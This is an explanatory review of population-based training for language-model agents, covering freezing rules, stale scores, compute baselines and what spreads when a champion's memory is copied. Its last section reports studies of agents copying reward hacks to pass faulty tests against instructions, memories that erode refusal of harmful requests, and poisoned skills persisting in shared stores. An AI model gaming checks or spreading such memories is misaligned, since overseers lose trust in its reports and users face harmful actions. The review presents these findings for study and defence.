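A fixed opponent is most useful when members train against one another. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II system that Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2019, trained twelve agents at a time within a pool of players called the league. Three were main agents, one for each playable race. The other nine, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. From time to time, the program froze a copy of an agent and added it to the league as a possible opponent. By the end, the league had almost 900 players, nearly all frozen.

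StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An early attack beats a player who has spent everything on economic growth, a strong early defence beats the attack, and economic growth beats overspending on defence. An agent that plays only against its current self can cycle through these strategies without improving. Once its opponent stops attacking early, defending against early attacks earns no reward, and further training can erase the skill, so early attacks start to work again.

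A frozen copy that attacks early will always attack early, so an agent that forgets the defence starts losing to it. AlphaStar's main agents played at least half of their games against frozen players, and met an opponent more often if they tended to lose to it. Suppose each opponent is drawn with a weight equal to the square of the agent's loss rate against it. An old attacker that the agent beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.1² = 0.01. If the agent forgets the defence and wins only 40% of the time, the weight rises to 0.6² = 0.36, so the agent gets far more practice against that attack. Vinyals and colleagues found that agents trained by self-play alone were also highly rated but forgot more. Frozen players protect only against strategies that some past player used, which is one reason the league also needed exploiters.

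Most language-model populations don't have this problem, because their members don't compete directly. FORGE's agents already face a fixed opponent, the scripted attacker B-line. PopuLoRA's teachers and students are in a situation closer to AlphaStar's. Testing the students on problems from a frozen copy of an early teacher would show whether they could still solve the kind of problem it set.

An old opponent should stay frozen even when it has become weak, because its value lies in not changing. But a member frozen as a finished solution needs more training or a replacement if it stops working.

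### What a freezing rule must specify

A rule for freezing finished solutions must specify a required score and a number of trials. "Freeze an agent when it succeeds five times in a row" is less strict than it sounds. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time will pass on its first five attempts with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. In a population of ten such agents, the chance that at least one does so is 84%.

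The rule is weaker still if the agent can keep trying until it has a streak. An agent with a 70% success rate needs about 17 attempts on average to get five successes in a row, and has a 73% chance of doing so within 20. A program that checks for streaks throughout training will therefore eventually freeze almost any decent agent.

Longer tests separate good agents from lucky ones much better:

| Rule | A 70% agent passes | A 95% agent passes |
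|---|---|---|
| 5 successes out of 5 | 17% | 77% |
| At least 18 out of 20 | 4% | 92% |
| At least 45 out of 50 | 0.07% | 96% |

The share of passing agents that are weak also depends on how many candidates are strong. If nine out of ten candidates succeed 70% of the time and one succeeds 95% of the time, about two thirds of the agents that pass the five-in-a-row test will be the weaker kind. Repeating a test also gives weak agents more chances to pass. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and takes the 20-attempt test after each of ten stages has about a 30% chance of passing at least once, even if it never improves.

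The rule must also specify whether a frozen member can still donate. If it can, and it was frozen because of a lucky streak, the program may copy its memory to the rest of the population. A frozen member also stops producing new scores that could correct the mistake, so requiring a fresh test before each donation is a sensible precaution. The rule should also specify what would reopen a frozen member, since a solution that deserved to pass can later go stale.

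### Scores from old checkpoints

A score goes stale and becomes misleading when the agent or text it is attached to has changed since the test. A text's score also goes stale when its reader changes, even if the text does not. PBPT mostly avoids stale scores for its past-record donors, because it stores each score with the weights that produced it.

*SkillForge* evolves its library of written skills while training a model with 7 billion parameters. A skill's fitness is the share of episodes in which the agent succeeded after receiving the skill. New skills start on trial and become active after enough uses. An active skill becomes stable if its fitness reaches 0.7, and the program retires it if its fitness falls below 0.4. Both steps also require a minimum number of uses.

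The stable state works like a reversible freeze. The agent still receives the skill, but the program can't retire it or use it as a parent for new versions unless its fitness first falls below an intermediate threshold. The gap between the thresholds prevents a small dip in fitness from removing a proven skill.

The fitness counts every use since before reinforcement learning began, so it mixes results from many versions of the model. Suppose an agent used a skill 100 times and succeeded 75 times. The agent then changes, and its success rate with the skill drops to 30%. The overall fitness takes another 350 uses to fall to 0.4:

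(75 + 0.3 × 350)/(100 + 350) = 0.4.

If the program counted only the last 50 uses, the fitness would fall below 0.4 after about 39 more uses. With the shorter record, the fitness would change much faster but also be noisier, so the program would retire more good skills by mistake.

### Lessons from an agent that behaved differently

A lesson can go stale even if its text doesn't change. Suppose a weak refund agent often confuses two open orders and writes the lesson "Handle only one refund per session". The advice helps at first. After more training, the agent can keep several orders apart, but the old rule makes it turn customers away.

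*SkillForge* reports many similar cases. Among 318 retired skills from earlier training runs, 57.2% had reached the stable state before retirement. Their average fitness peaked at 0.67 and had fallen by 0.28 when the program retired them. The people who labelled the failures blamed rigid procedures most often.

Some of that fall may be luck, because a skill's peak is the highest of many noisy scores. The fitness score also gives every skill in a successful episode the same credit, whether or not it helped. As a check, the developers estimated the effect of leaving out each skill separately, and the estimates agreed with 93% of the decisions to retire a skill. Most of the retired skills had therefore probably become unhelpful.

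Retiring skills seems to have helped a little. When the developers turned off both retirement and the limit on the library's size, success fell from 92.4% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, from 78.4% to 75.9% on WebShop and from 48.7% to 47.9% on questions that required searching. Each version had only one training run, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The program kept most skills, retiring 32 of 132 in the main ALFWorld run.

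A lesson may mislead even the agent that wrote it. Yin and colleagues built a system called Anchor to catch such lessons before they enter the memory. After an episode, a language model chooses up to five important decisions, writes a lesson about each and labels the original action as good or bad. Anchor then returns to each decision and compares the model's action probabilities with and without the lesson, but doesn't carry out any action.

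Anchor keeps a lesson only if it changes the model's action probabilities enough in the right direction. A lesson from a good decision must make the original action the model's top choice and raise its probability by at least 4 percentage points. A lesson from a mistake must either lower the action's probability by at least 10 percentage points or make another action the top choice. In the refund shop, a note drawn from Agent A's mistake should make refunding the wrong J. Smith less likely. If the note makes that refund more likely, Anchor rejects it, even if it sounds sensible.

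The model, Qwen3.5-27B, collected lessons on 200 ALFWorld tasks and then attempted the test tasks without changing its memory.

| Lessons kept | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| All | 73.4% |
| Those that changed the probabilities enough | 74.9% |
| Those that also changed them in the right direction | 96.3% |

Anchor kept 41% fewer lessons than the version that kept them all. Nearly all of the gain came from checking the direction of a lesson's influence on an agent, so the amount of influence is a poor guide to the lesson's value. On ALFWorld, the check uses only the first token of an action, typically the verb, so it can't distinguish taking the right mug from taking the wrong one. The improvement over keeping every lesson is still too large to plausibly be luck. Anchor's lead over the best rival memory system, which scored 92.5%, is less certain. The 402 test tasks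 are exactly three times the standard 134 in every category, so they are probably three attempts at each task. In that case, the lead would be about five tasks out of 134.

These tests used the same model to write and read the lessons. In *SEDM*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2025) address sharing lessons between agents. Before sharing a memory, their system compares results on a task with and without the memory's text. They warn that testing on the task the memory came from can overestimate its value, so their stricter version uses similar tasks that the agent hasn't seen.

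A second check happens when an agent receives the memories. A small model predicts the agent's chance of success with and without them, and they are added to the prompt only if the expected gain is worth the extra text. On HotpotQA, this selective use did about as well as always using the memories (32.9% against 33.3%) with 18% fewer input tokens. On questions about long conversations, selective use did better than always using the memories and better than never using them, for each of the two memories tested. A program could similarly broadcast the champion's lessons to every agent and have each agent use only those predicted to help with its current task.

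Sometimes a written lesson becomes unnecessary because the agent has learned it. *ENGRAM* (2026) trains experience into a model's weights. Before deleting a written memory, it compares the updated model without the memory to the original model with it. This comparison is a better test than the memory's age, because an old memory may still be the only source of some knowledge.

### When the task, the tools or the model change

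A frozen solution can also fail because of changes around it. The refund shop might rename a tool, change its coupon policy or move to a new language model. The agent's memory would be the same as when it passed the original test, but its old score would no longer be a good guide to its performance.

Giampieri used Cortex, his tool for testing written instructions, to measure the effect of a new model. He built a small software project with conventions that an agent couldn't guess, such as reading the current time only through the project's own clock. The weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, repeatedly broke these conventions, and Cortex turned the resulting corrections into instructions.

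The instructions from one run raised Haiku's success rate on new tasks involving these conventions from 20.8% to 87.5%. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, succeeded 88.9% of the time without the instructions and 94.4% with them. The 5.6-point gain has a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to 13.9, so it could be zero.

Cortex re-tests an existing instruction with the same comparison it uses for new ones, making three attempts per task with the instruction and three without. It deletes the instruction only if the agent used it and removing it did not measurably worsen the results. Cortex makes each deletion before starting the next test because two instructions with the same content could otherwise each seem unnecessary while the other was present, and it would delete both.

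With Haiku, removing any one of the four instructions reduced the number of successful attempts by at least nine, so Cortex kept them all. With Sonnet, it classified two as removable. One was a rule about calculating money, and Sonnet passed all the new money tasks without any instructions, so that decision looks right. The other was a checklist for adding export formats. On new tasks of that type, the instructions still seemed to add 11 points (interval −11 to 39), so Cortex may have deleted something useful.

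Cortex can also keep skills that don help. Giampieri deliberately added a useless skill, and Cortex kept it because two tasks happened to go worse without it, even though the agent had never opened the skill.

An instruction can also become useless when the work moves to a different part of the project. In another run, Cortex wrote rules for money tasks that loaded only when the agent read one of five named files. The rules had passed their tests on the training tasks. In 30 attempts at new money tasks, the agent never read those files, so the rules never loaded, and the success rate was 26.7% with or without them.

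An unused instruction may still be useful. If none of ten test requests involves a coupon, removing Agent D's rule about refunding the amount paid won't change the results. Cortex would mark the rule as unmeasured and keep it. Anchor and SEDM instead gradually downgrade memories that go unused or become stale, and can eventually delete them. That saves space but could remove advice for rare emergencies. Giampieri cites a study of physical agents in which deleting apparently unnecessary clauses left safety conditions such as consent untested.

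Some instructions carry over well to a new model. *Decision Context* (2026) compiles past experience into rules and supplies them when a trigger matches. It reports average compliance between 0.93 and 0.97 on each of five further models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, which is good evidence that different models can follow such rules. Cortex measured whether the new model did better with the rules than without them, which is a different question because a model can perfectly follow an instruction it doesn't need.

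### Permanent freezing or periodic re-testing

Permanently freezing a solution is reasonable when the task, tools and model all stay fixed. Anchor's memory worked well on ALFWorld after Yin and colleagues stopped changing it, and CAGE-2's network and scripted attacker also stay the same. A solution that passed a long test under such conditions should continue to work, and retesting it mostly increases the risk of removing it because of an unlucky result.

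Suppose a program re-tests a frozen agent every month and reopens it if it gets fewer than 18 successes out of 20. An agent that truly succeeds 95% of the time has a 61% chance of being reopened by mistake at least once in a year. Setting a lower threshold for reopening than for freezing, as *SkillForge* does for its stable skills, prevents most of these false alarms. If the program reopens the agent only when it gets fewer than 15 successes, the yearly chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.4%. An agent whose true rate had dropped to 50% would still fail a single test 98% of the time. An agent that had dropped only to 70% would fail 58% of the time, so the program would often need two or three tests to notice the decline.

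Re-testing is much more valuable after a known change. Someone who has just switched the model or updated a tool knows that the old scores are doubtful and can re-test every frozen solution. Cortex tests all its instructions after a change of model and only a few doubtful ones at other times. Silent changes, such as a gradual shift in customers' requests, still require occasional tests on recent tasks.

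The choice therefore depends on how often conditions change, whether anyone can detect the changes, and how much damage a stale solution does before the next test. The existing studies don't compare the options directly. Cortex tested one set of instructions with one stronger model, while SkillForge used its skills with a model that was still training.

A comparison could start with identical populations of agents that have met a freezing standard. One group would stay frozen permanently, another would be tested at regular intervals, and a third would be tested only after an announced change. Each group would have the same total number of episodes, including tests and any retraining. After a long period without changes, the researchers would rename a tool, replace the model and switch CAGE-2's attacker from B-line to Meander, one at a time, announcing some changes and hiding others.

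The best policy would be the one with the highest average performance over the whole period. Counting how many good agents the program reopened by mistake, and how many episodes stale agents played before it detected them, would help explain the result. If regular testing lost more performance during the quiet period than it saved after the hidden changes, permanent freezing with tests after announced changes would be the better policy.

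## Is a population worth its compute?

A population can beat a single agent simply by spending more. Its training bill is

S × N × (E + R + V),

where S is the number of stages, N is the number of members still learning, and E, R and V are what one member spends per stage on training episodes, reflection and evaluation. If members freeze along the way, N falls and each stage needs its own term.

Training ten members for five stages takes 50 member-stages. If two members freeze after each stage, the number still learning falls from 10 to 8, 6, 4 and then 2, for a total of 30 member-stages. Suppose that in each stage a member plays 20 training episodes, writes ten reflections that each use a fifth as much compute as an episode, and plays ten test episodes. Each member-stage then uses as much compute as 32 episodes. The full run uses the compute of 1,600 episodes, and the run with freezing uses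 that of 960, which is 40% less.

The saving is easy to lose. If no member graduates until after the third stage, the run takes 44 member-stages, a saving of only 12%. Giving every frozen member ten fresh test episodes in each later stage adds back 200 episodes. Raising the number of test episodes per stage from ten to 50, to make scores more reliable, brings the run with freezing to 2,160 episodes, more than the original run used without freezing.

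### Compute, waiting time and running costs

Ten members training in parallel finish in the time of five stages, while one agent with the same compute budget needs 50 consecutive stages. Freezing members reduces total compute but doesn't shorten the wait, because the last members still need all five stages. Someone with idle machines may reasonably use a population just to finish sooner. The extra wait can be small when members share a model, as the eight adapters did in *PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026).

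Using the finished agent takes additional compute. If reading a champion's memory adds half an episode of compute to each later task, then after 3,200 tasks the extra reading has used as much compute as the whole 1,600-episode training run. Trained weights don't add this reading, and engineers can merge an adapter into its model before use.

### Four baselines

One long run tests whether the work needs several learners by giving the whole budget to a single learner that uses the same learning method. In the earlier example with three lessons, one agent with the combined budget did slightly better than ten agents that copied from one another.

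Independent runs, with the best one kept at the end, test whether copying adds anything to having several tries.

Repeated sampling uses extra compute on each task instead of on training. The original agent attempts each task several times, and a vote or an automatic check picks the answer. A vote over five attempts takes five episodes per task, while the trained agent with the longer memory uses the equivalent of 1.5. If the two are equally good, voting uses less compute in total until about 460 tasks, when the trained agent's savings make up for its 1,600 episodes of training. But some tasks don't allow repeated attempts. The refund shop, for example, can't pay a customer five times and then choose which payment to keep.

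In a simple loop, one model repeatedly revises a single prompt, program or memory, and it can see its earlier attempts and their scores. The model decides what to try next without rules for choosing parents or combining them.

Few of the main results come with more than one or two of these.

| Method | Main comparison | Missing baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 algorithm | The same number of independent runs | One long run |
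| DexPBT | Independent runs with the same total compute | One long run |
| MF-PBT | Ordinary populations and independent agents | One long run |
| FORGE | Agents without memory and lone Reflexion agents | Independent runs with the best memory kept |
| PBPT | Independent runs with the same total compute | One long run |
| PopuLoRA | One agent with an eighth of the total compute | Eight independent runs, or one long run |
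| GEPA | Always revising the top scorer | Independent searches with the best kept |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Isolated evolution at about the same cost | A simple loop |

PopuLoRA's comparison matches compute only per member, so the population can use more in total. Such a comparison can show what a designer gains from adding machines, but not whether a population is the best way to use them. EvoChamber's comparison with a single agent has a similar problem.

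The PBPT comparison by Xu and colleagues is much fairer because both sides used equal GPU-hours. A single long run would have trained one model for 528 hours instead of 66, or on all 32 processors at once. This would probably have been useless with the poor settings, because those runs collapsed, but it might have been competitive with the tuned ones.

### Plain searches at the same price

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares elaborate program searches with two simple ones. Random sampling generates many programs independently with a model and keeps the best. Sequential sampling has the model write a batch of programs, shows it a random few of those that ran, and has it write another batch. Neither method uses scores to choose parents, so neither selects a best program until the end.

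The researchers gave each method $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a square. Random sampling matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The two sampling methods took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, and its average rank was almost the same as sequential sampling's (1.9 against 1.8), so the result is closer to a tie than a loss for ShinkaEvolve. Poor configuration is unlikely to explain the result, since the *ShinkaEvolve* paper's first author helped with the system's runs.

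Changes to the prompt and the problem statement mattered more than the search itself. ShinkaEvolve found its best-known circle packing in all three runs with expert hints in its prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. On another problem, every method lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, then reached 0.3482 after the researchers restated the problem.

In a separate test on agents, each method designed a program that calls a small model several times to answer competition mathematics questions. The programs chosen by ShinkaEvolve, random sampling and ADAS, another automated design method, all did worse on new questions than a vote over the model's own repeated answers. When Gideoni and colleagues re-scored the programs ten times, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49% chance of beating random sampling's. Random sampling did about as well as a vote over ten answers when the researchers re-tested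 its most promising candidates before choosing. Voting suits these questions unusually well because every answer is a single number.

But random sampling matched or beat the specialised system AIDE in only two of ten data-science competitions with a 24-hour limit, while sequential sampling did so in six. Seeing earlier work, even unranked, seems to help in these competitions.

### SimpleEvol: one agent that keeps revising

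*SimpleEvol* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple loop more directly. A model writes a heuristic, a short program for solving a hard planning problem, and receives its score, running time and errors before writing the next one. After every five attempts, the model condenses the history into brief notes. The paper compared this loop with methods including FunSearch with its islands, EoH and ReEvo, which both evolve a population, and MCTS-AHD, which searches a tree of programs.

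Each method could evaluate 820 heuristics per run and was run three times with each of ten language models. The table shows how much worse the resulting routes were than a reference solution, so lower is better. One problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city, and the other is to plan deliveries for vehicles with limited capacity.

| Method | Tour, ten models | Tour, GPT-5-mini | Deliveries, ten models | Deliveries, GPT-5-mini |
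|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 12.58% | 6.91% | 5.08% | 2.97% |
| FunSearch | 12.75% | 7.73% | 6.05% | 3.44% |
| EoH | 14.22% | 8.59% | 5.54% | 3.90% |
| ReEvo | 14.48% | 10.05% | 5.59% | 3.61% |
| MCTS-AHD | 13.55% | 9.75% | 4.84% | 3.71% |

SimpleEvol led on both problems with GPT-5-mini, the strongest of the ten models by the researchers' measure. But on average across all ten, MCTS-AHD led on deliveries, and SimpleEvol beat FunSearch on tours by only a tiny margin.

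Each method had the same budget of heuristics, but the methods did not cost the same to run. SimpleEvol keeps its history in the prompt, so on the tour problem it read 4.5 million tokens per run, compared with 0.7 million for EoH. If output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, SimpleEvol cost nearly two and a half times as much as EoH and about the same as ReEvo. EoH could have tried about 2,000 heuristics for the same money. SimpleEvol also took 10.6 hours, compared with 5.2 for EoH and 3.6 for ReEvo, partly because it can't try several candidates at once.

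Zhu and colleagues are more interested in how fast each method improves as the model gets stronger. SimpleEvol improved fastest on both problems, which they take as a reason to remove hand-built search rules. The finding that it improves faster than the two population methods and MCTS-AHD is fairly well supported, but their analysis gives only a 79% to 86% probability that it improves faster than FunSearch. The ranking also depends on the budget, since EoH or FunSearch gained most from a stronger model after 50 or 100 heuristics, and SimpleEvol led only from 200 onwards.

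SimpleEvol still keeps the best heuristic so far in its notes. Removing it raised the gap on 50-city tours from 10.0% to 14.6%, and on 50-customer deliveries from 3.1% to 11.5%. This is good evidence for keeping the best heuristic, but a system can do that without ten agents.

### Where evolution beat repeated tries

Another comparison also favours evolution. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) uses a model to write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. Every method had ten runs of 64 proposals each. The version that evolved programs from scratch used 16 proposals for first drafts and 48 for revisions, and it kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first proposals. These scores come from the same network data that guided the search, so they are weaker evidence of performance on new data.

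*CyberEvolver* (2026) evolves agents for security exercises and compares them with repeated attempts by the original agent. Increasing the original agent's attempts from four to 16 raised its success rate by only 1.4% on average, and the evolved agents scored 13.6% above its 16-attempt result. The original agent seems to have reached a limit that more attempts couldn't overcome.

Both results show that revising can beat starting over. Neither comparison includes a single agent that keeps revising its own work, so the results don't show that revision needs a population.

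Evolution can also waste much of its budget. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that about 30% of the lines added to evolving programs were exact copies of lines the search had already deleted. This share grew during 118 of 121 runs. Most of the budget went to branches that contributed nothing to the final program. On mathematical problems, using a standard optimizer to tune the numbers in one program from the middle of a run often matched or beat the final result.

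### Returns to a larger population

Adding independent runs brings sharply diminishing returns. If their true quality follows a bell curve, the best of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of eight 1.42 and the best of 16 1.77. With a standard deviation of 3.4 points, as in one set of PBPT's independent runs, going from eight runs to 16 would double the compute and add about 1.2 points, if the tests identify the best run. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their skill files, where the advantage beyond luck was already clear with five candidates and still small with all 100.

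Adding agents still brings diminishing returns when they copy the leader. In the example with three lessons and four stages, five agents have a 60% chance of learning all three lessons, ten have 94% and 20 have 99.9%. Once at least one agent nearly always finds the next lesson, extra agents mostly find the same one. Giving the ten agents a fifth stage would raise their chance to 99% and use 50 member-stages, compared with 80 for 20 agents over four stages.

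In the few measurements from language-model agents, larger populations helped little. EvoPrompt, EvoChamber and PopuLoRA gained about a point at most from them, and PBPT's small gain from doubling its population may be partly luck. None of these results suggests starting with a large population, although the 2017 experiments with neural networks needed one for consistent gains.

### What each side can answer

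A supporter of populations can object that the plain methods were tested on easy tasks with small budgets. A model can often write a decent circle-packing program on the first try, whereas an agent defending a network has to learn from episodes. Gideoni and colleagues reply that their budgets were at or above the usual level for these tasks, and they cite later work in which a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve on mathematical proofs at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

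The strongest argument for populations is that they can reduce the need for hand tuning, which uses compute that equal-budget comparisons usually leave out. Xu and colleagues tuned their settings by hand over successive trial runs, and the GPU-hours they report don't include those trials. On the logic puzzles, PBPT's best-validated model from poor settings came within 1.3 points of the best-validated independent run from tuned settings. If the tuning used as much compute as the eight runs, the independent approach took twice as much compute for that small lead.

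For written memories and prompts, current evidence favours trying a simple loop first. It is easy to build, and it did well against populations in tests, even though the models tested are far weaker than today's best. A population becomes more attractive when time is short, when agents learning alone stall or collapse, or when one useful discovery can help many agents.

A decisive comparison would give the same model and starting agent to five methods: a population with broadcasts, independent runs with the best one kept, one long run, a simple loop, and repeated sampling by the untrained agent. The compute total would include every test episode, every token and any earlier tuning. Researchers would have to set the number of later tasks in advance, say 100 and 10,000, because repeated sampling uses all its compute on those tasks.

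They would repeat each method several times and score the chosen agents on fresh tasks at several compute budgets, since SimpleEvol's results suggest that the ranking can change as compute increases. CAGE-2 would be a good setting because FORGE already reports large gains there. If the population scored highest with the same total compute, it would be worth its compute. If it only tied with the long run or the loop, its remaining advantage would be speed, and a designer could decide whether finishing in five stages instead of 50 is worth the extra machines.

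## What else spreads when a winner is copied?

Copying a winner copies everything in its memory or weights, including faults that raised its score or had no effect on it. If exploiting a flaw in the test, known as reward hacking, is easier than doing the task, the member of the population that finds the flaw will tend to win. Some agents that rewrite their own code have earned high scores by defeating a check instead of doing the work.

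An agent can learn an exploit without intending to cheat. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent behaved well until it granted one unreasonable refund and got a high rating for it. After that, its memory linked refunds with good ratings, and its behaviour suddenly got much worse. If the refund shop ranked its agents by customer ratings, this one could become champion, and the others would learn from its broadcast to grant unreasonable refunds.

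Repeating the same test usually exposes a winner that was chosen by luck, but it doesn't expose one that exploits a flaw in the test, because the exploit works every time. Making the scores less noisy therefore leads selection to pick exploits more reliably.

If ten agents each have a 5% chance per stage of finding an exploit that beats any honest score, the chance that at least one finds it within four stages is 87%. If the agents never copy one another, about two will have the exploit at the end, on average. If the program broadcasts the champion's memory after every stage, all ten will have it in those 87% of cases. Keeping the top scorer from ten independent runs would select a cheat just as often, but broadcasting also removes the honest agents that a designer could otherwise fall back on.

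*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines when a faulty check does the most harm, though in training a single model rather than a population. If a share p of answers pass the check and a share q of those are wrong, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). For example, if p doubles from 40% to 80% while q rises from 50% to 80%, correct answers fall from 20% to 16%. When half of the passing answers were wrong at the start, training raised p but lowered the share of correct answers. When only a tenth were wrong at the start, both rose throughout the experiment. Exploits are therefore most dangerous on hard tasks, where honest work seldom passes.

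### Agents that saw a teammate cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. The agents solved programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to write code around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

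When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a file with their teammates' earlier code and a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models varied widely. A single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

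Rejecting the cheat helped, but many agents still cheated. When the file included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the code still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments with labels, because whether an agent had a cheating neighbour depended partly on what the agents had already done. The spread also depended on the task, since no agent cheated on a second problem.

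In all these experiments, cheating spread when agents read what others had done and then wrote their own code. This was not population-based training, because no program ranked the agents, overwrote their memories or changed their weights.

The results still support the limited inference that agents in a population may follow a cheat in a broadcast memory even if their instructions forbid cheating. Such a memory also comes with a sign of approval, because it belongs to the champion. But one of the experiments suggests that written notes spread cheating only weakly. When fresh agents received notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, 39% of them cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% when the notes came from an agent that had seen an empty file. FORGE's agents return to the same task, where a note about an exploit would be more useful. Copied weights could spread a cheat more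 directly, because they change the recipient itself instead of giving it advice it could ignore.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to selection in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, because they passed on only code that a flawed check had accepted. They trained small open models against this check until the models cheated, then showed the accepted code to other models as examples. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in about 52% of its submissions after seeing three examples and 85% after seeing ten, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%.

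In a further experiment, each agent in a chain learned from the accepted code of the agent before it. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left. With one model, it increased along the chain, and the justifications for it became more persuasive. This fits the idea that exploits are most successful on tasks where honest solutions rarely pass.

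Choosing a well-behaved model does not reliably prevent cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, but two other Claude Opus models cheated in the chains and examples that Hu and colleagues tested. The OpenAI models showed the reverse pattern.

### Memories that make agents less safe

Copying a champion can also spread a fault unrelated to cheating. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on seven models collect memories from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. All seven became more likely to carry out such requests on all three benchmarks. On a web-browsing benchmark, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

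The memories described how to complete tasks and contained no examples of refusing. Giving an agent more of them at once made it less safe. To check whether the longer prompt caused this, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, and the web-browsing rates stayed close to their starting levels. Adding memories of refusals limited the loss of safety, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

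Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a programming agent, which refused 99.4% of harmful requests before it built up a memory and 54.4% afterwards. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

The same study has a result closer to champion selection. A program searched for a better workflow over 20 rounds, and the researchers kept the one that scored highest on ordinary programming tasks. That workflow refused 5.6% of harmful requests, compared with 36.3% for the original. The score measured only programming, so the search did not favour workflows that kept refusing harmful requests. The comparison covers one model, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

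None of these experiments broadcast a memory to other agents. But the models' weights stayed fixed in the memory experiments, so the text alone caused the decline, and giving the same text to other agents with the same model would probably have a similar effect.

### Poisoned memories that outlast their source

In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) list FORGE's broadcast among the ways that agents gain reusable memories. They warn that a fault can take effect in every copy, and that correcting the original does not correct the copies. In one attack they describe, a poisoned memory moves from one agent's private store into a shared one, and agents that were never exposed to the original attack then use it.

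In another study in the survey, researchers planted eight malicious skills in a library. Agents imitated them when writing their own skills, then imitated those copies in later skills. Five rounds after the start, when the planted skills were gone, agents using Qwen3 still reproduced the malicious pattern in 68% of tasks. Agents using DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned to normal as soon as the planted skills disappeared.

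These studies involve deliberate attacks, so they show what copying can spread, not how often a harmful memory arises by itself.

### What a broadcast makes easier to check

Supporters of broadcasting can reply that a fault in a text memory is easier to find and remove than one in model weights. A person can compare the memory line by line with its previous version and delete the faulty sentence.

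A broadcast also means the reviewer only has to check the champion's lessons. If ten agents each write three lessons between broadcasts, the reviewer reads three instead of 30. Deleting the other 27 makes the population less diverse but easier to supervise.

Reading a memory doesn't always reveal the harm it can cause, though. A careful reviewer would probably have approved every memory that Zhao and colleagues collected from harmless tasks, because the harm appeared only when agents used them on dangerous requests. A better review would also give the champion's memory to a test copy of an agent and check how the copy responds to a fixed set of requests that it should refuse.

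### Hidden tests and review before broadcast

A hidden test measures the same skill with cases that the agents can't see. Hu and colleagues used a stricter check only for auditing, not for training. In one of their settings, the pass rate on the flawed check rose during training while the rate on the strict one stayed near zero. This is good evidence that a second test can expose cheating. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, but didn't test the idea. If a hidden test chooses every champion, the population may adapt to its flaws too, so a designer needs another test that isn't used for selection.

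The evidence for review is more direct. Hu and colleagues found that fewer cheats got through when either the programming agent or a separate agent reviewed the code, although separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Chen and colleagues describe a system that checks memories when agents write, retrieve, share or reuse them. It cut the success rate of attacks from 38.2% to 0.9% on one benchmark and from 34.7% to 0.2% on another.

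Vaid's experiment with the AI reviewer suggests that a rejected item should also be hidden from other agents, though this remedy still needs testing. Group-Evolving Agents could be vulnerable to rejected items spreading, because each parent reads the other's failed attempts and full logs. Timing also matters. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

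### Lineage records and rollback

A lineage record lists where each lesson came from, what it built on and which agents received it. The refund shop's record might look like this:

| Lesson | Author | Stage | Built on | Copied to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the parcel has shipped, create a return label first | B | 1 | None | A, C, D |
| 2. Offer a refund before the customer asks | C | 2 | None | A, B, D |
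| 3. When offering a refund, skip the order check | A | 3 | Lesson 2 | B, C, D |
| 4. Refund the amount paid, not the list price | D | 4 | None | A, B, C |

If the shop discovers that Lesson 2 is harmful, it can see from the record that Lesson 3 depends on it and that all four agents have both. The shop can then delete Lessons 2 and 3 and keep the others. Without the record, the safe choice would be to restore every agent's memory from the end of stage 1, which would also delete Lesson 4. Copied weights contain no separate lesson to delete, so the designer usually has to restore an earlier version or remove the fault through more training.

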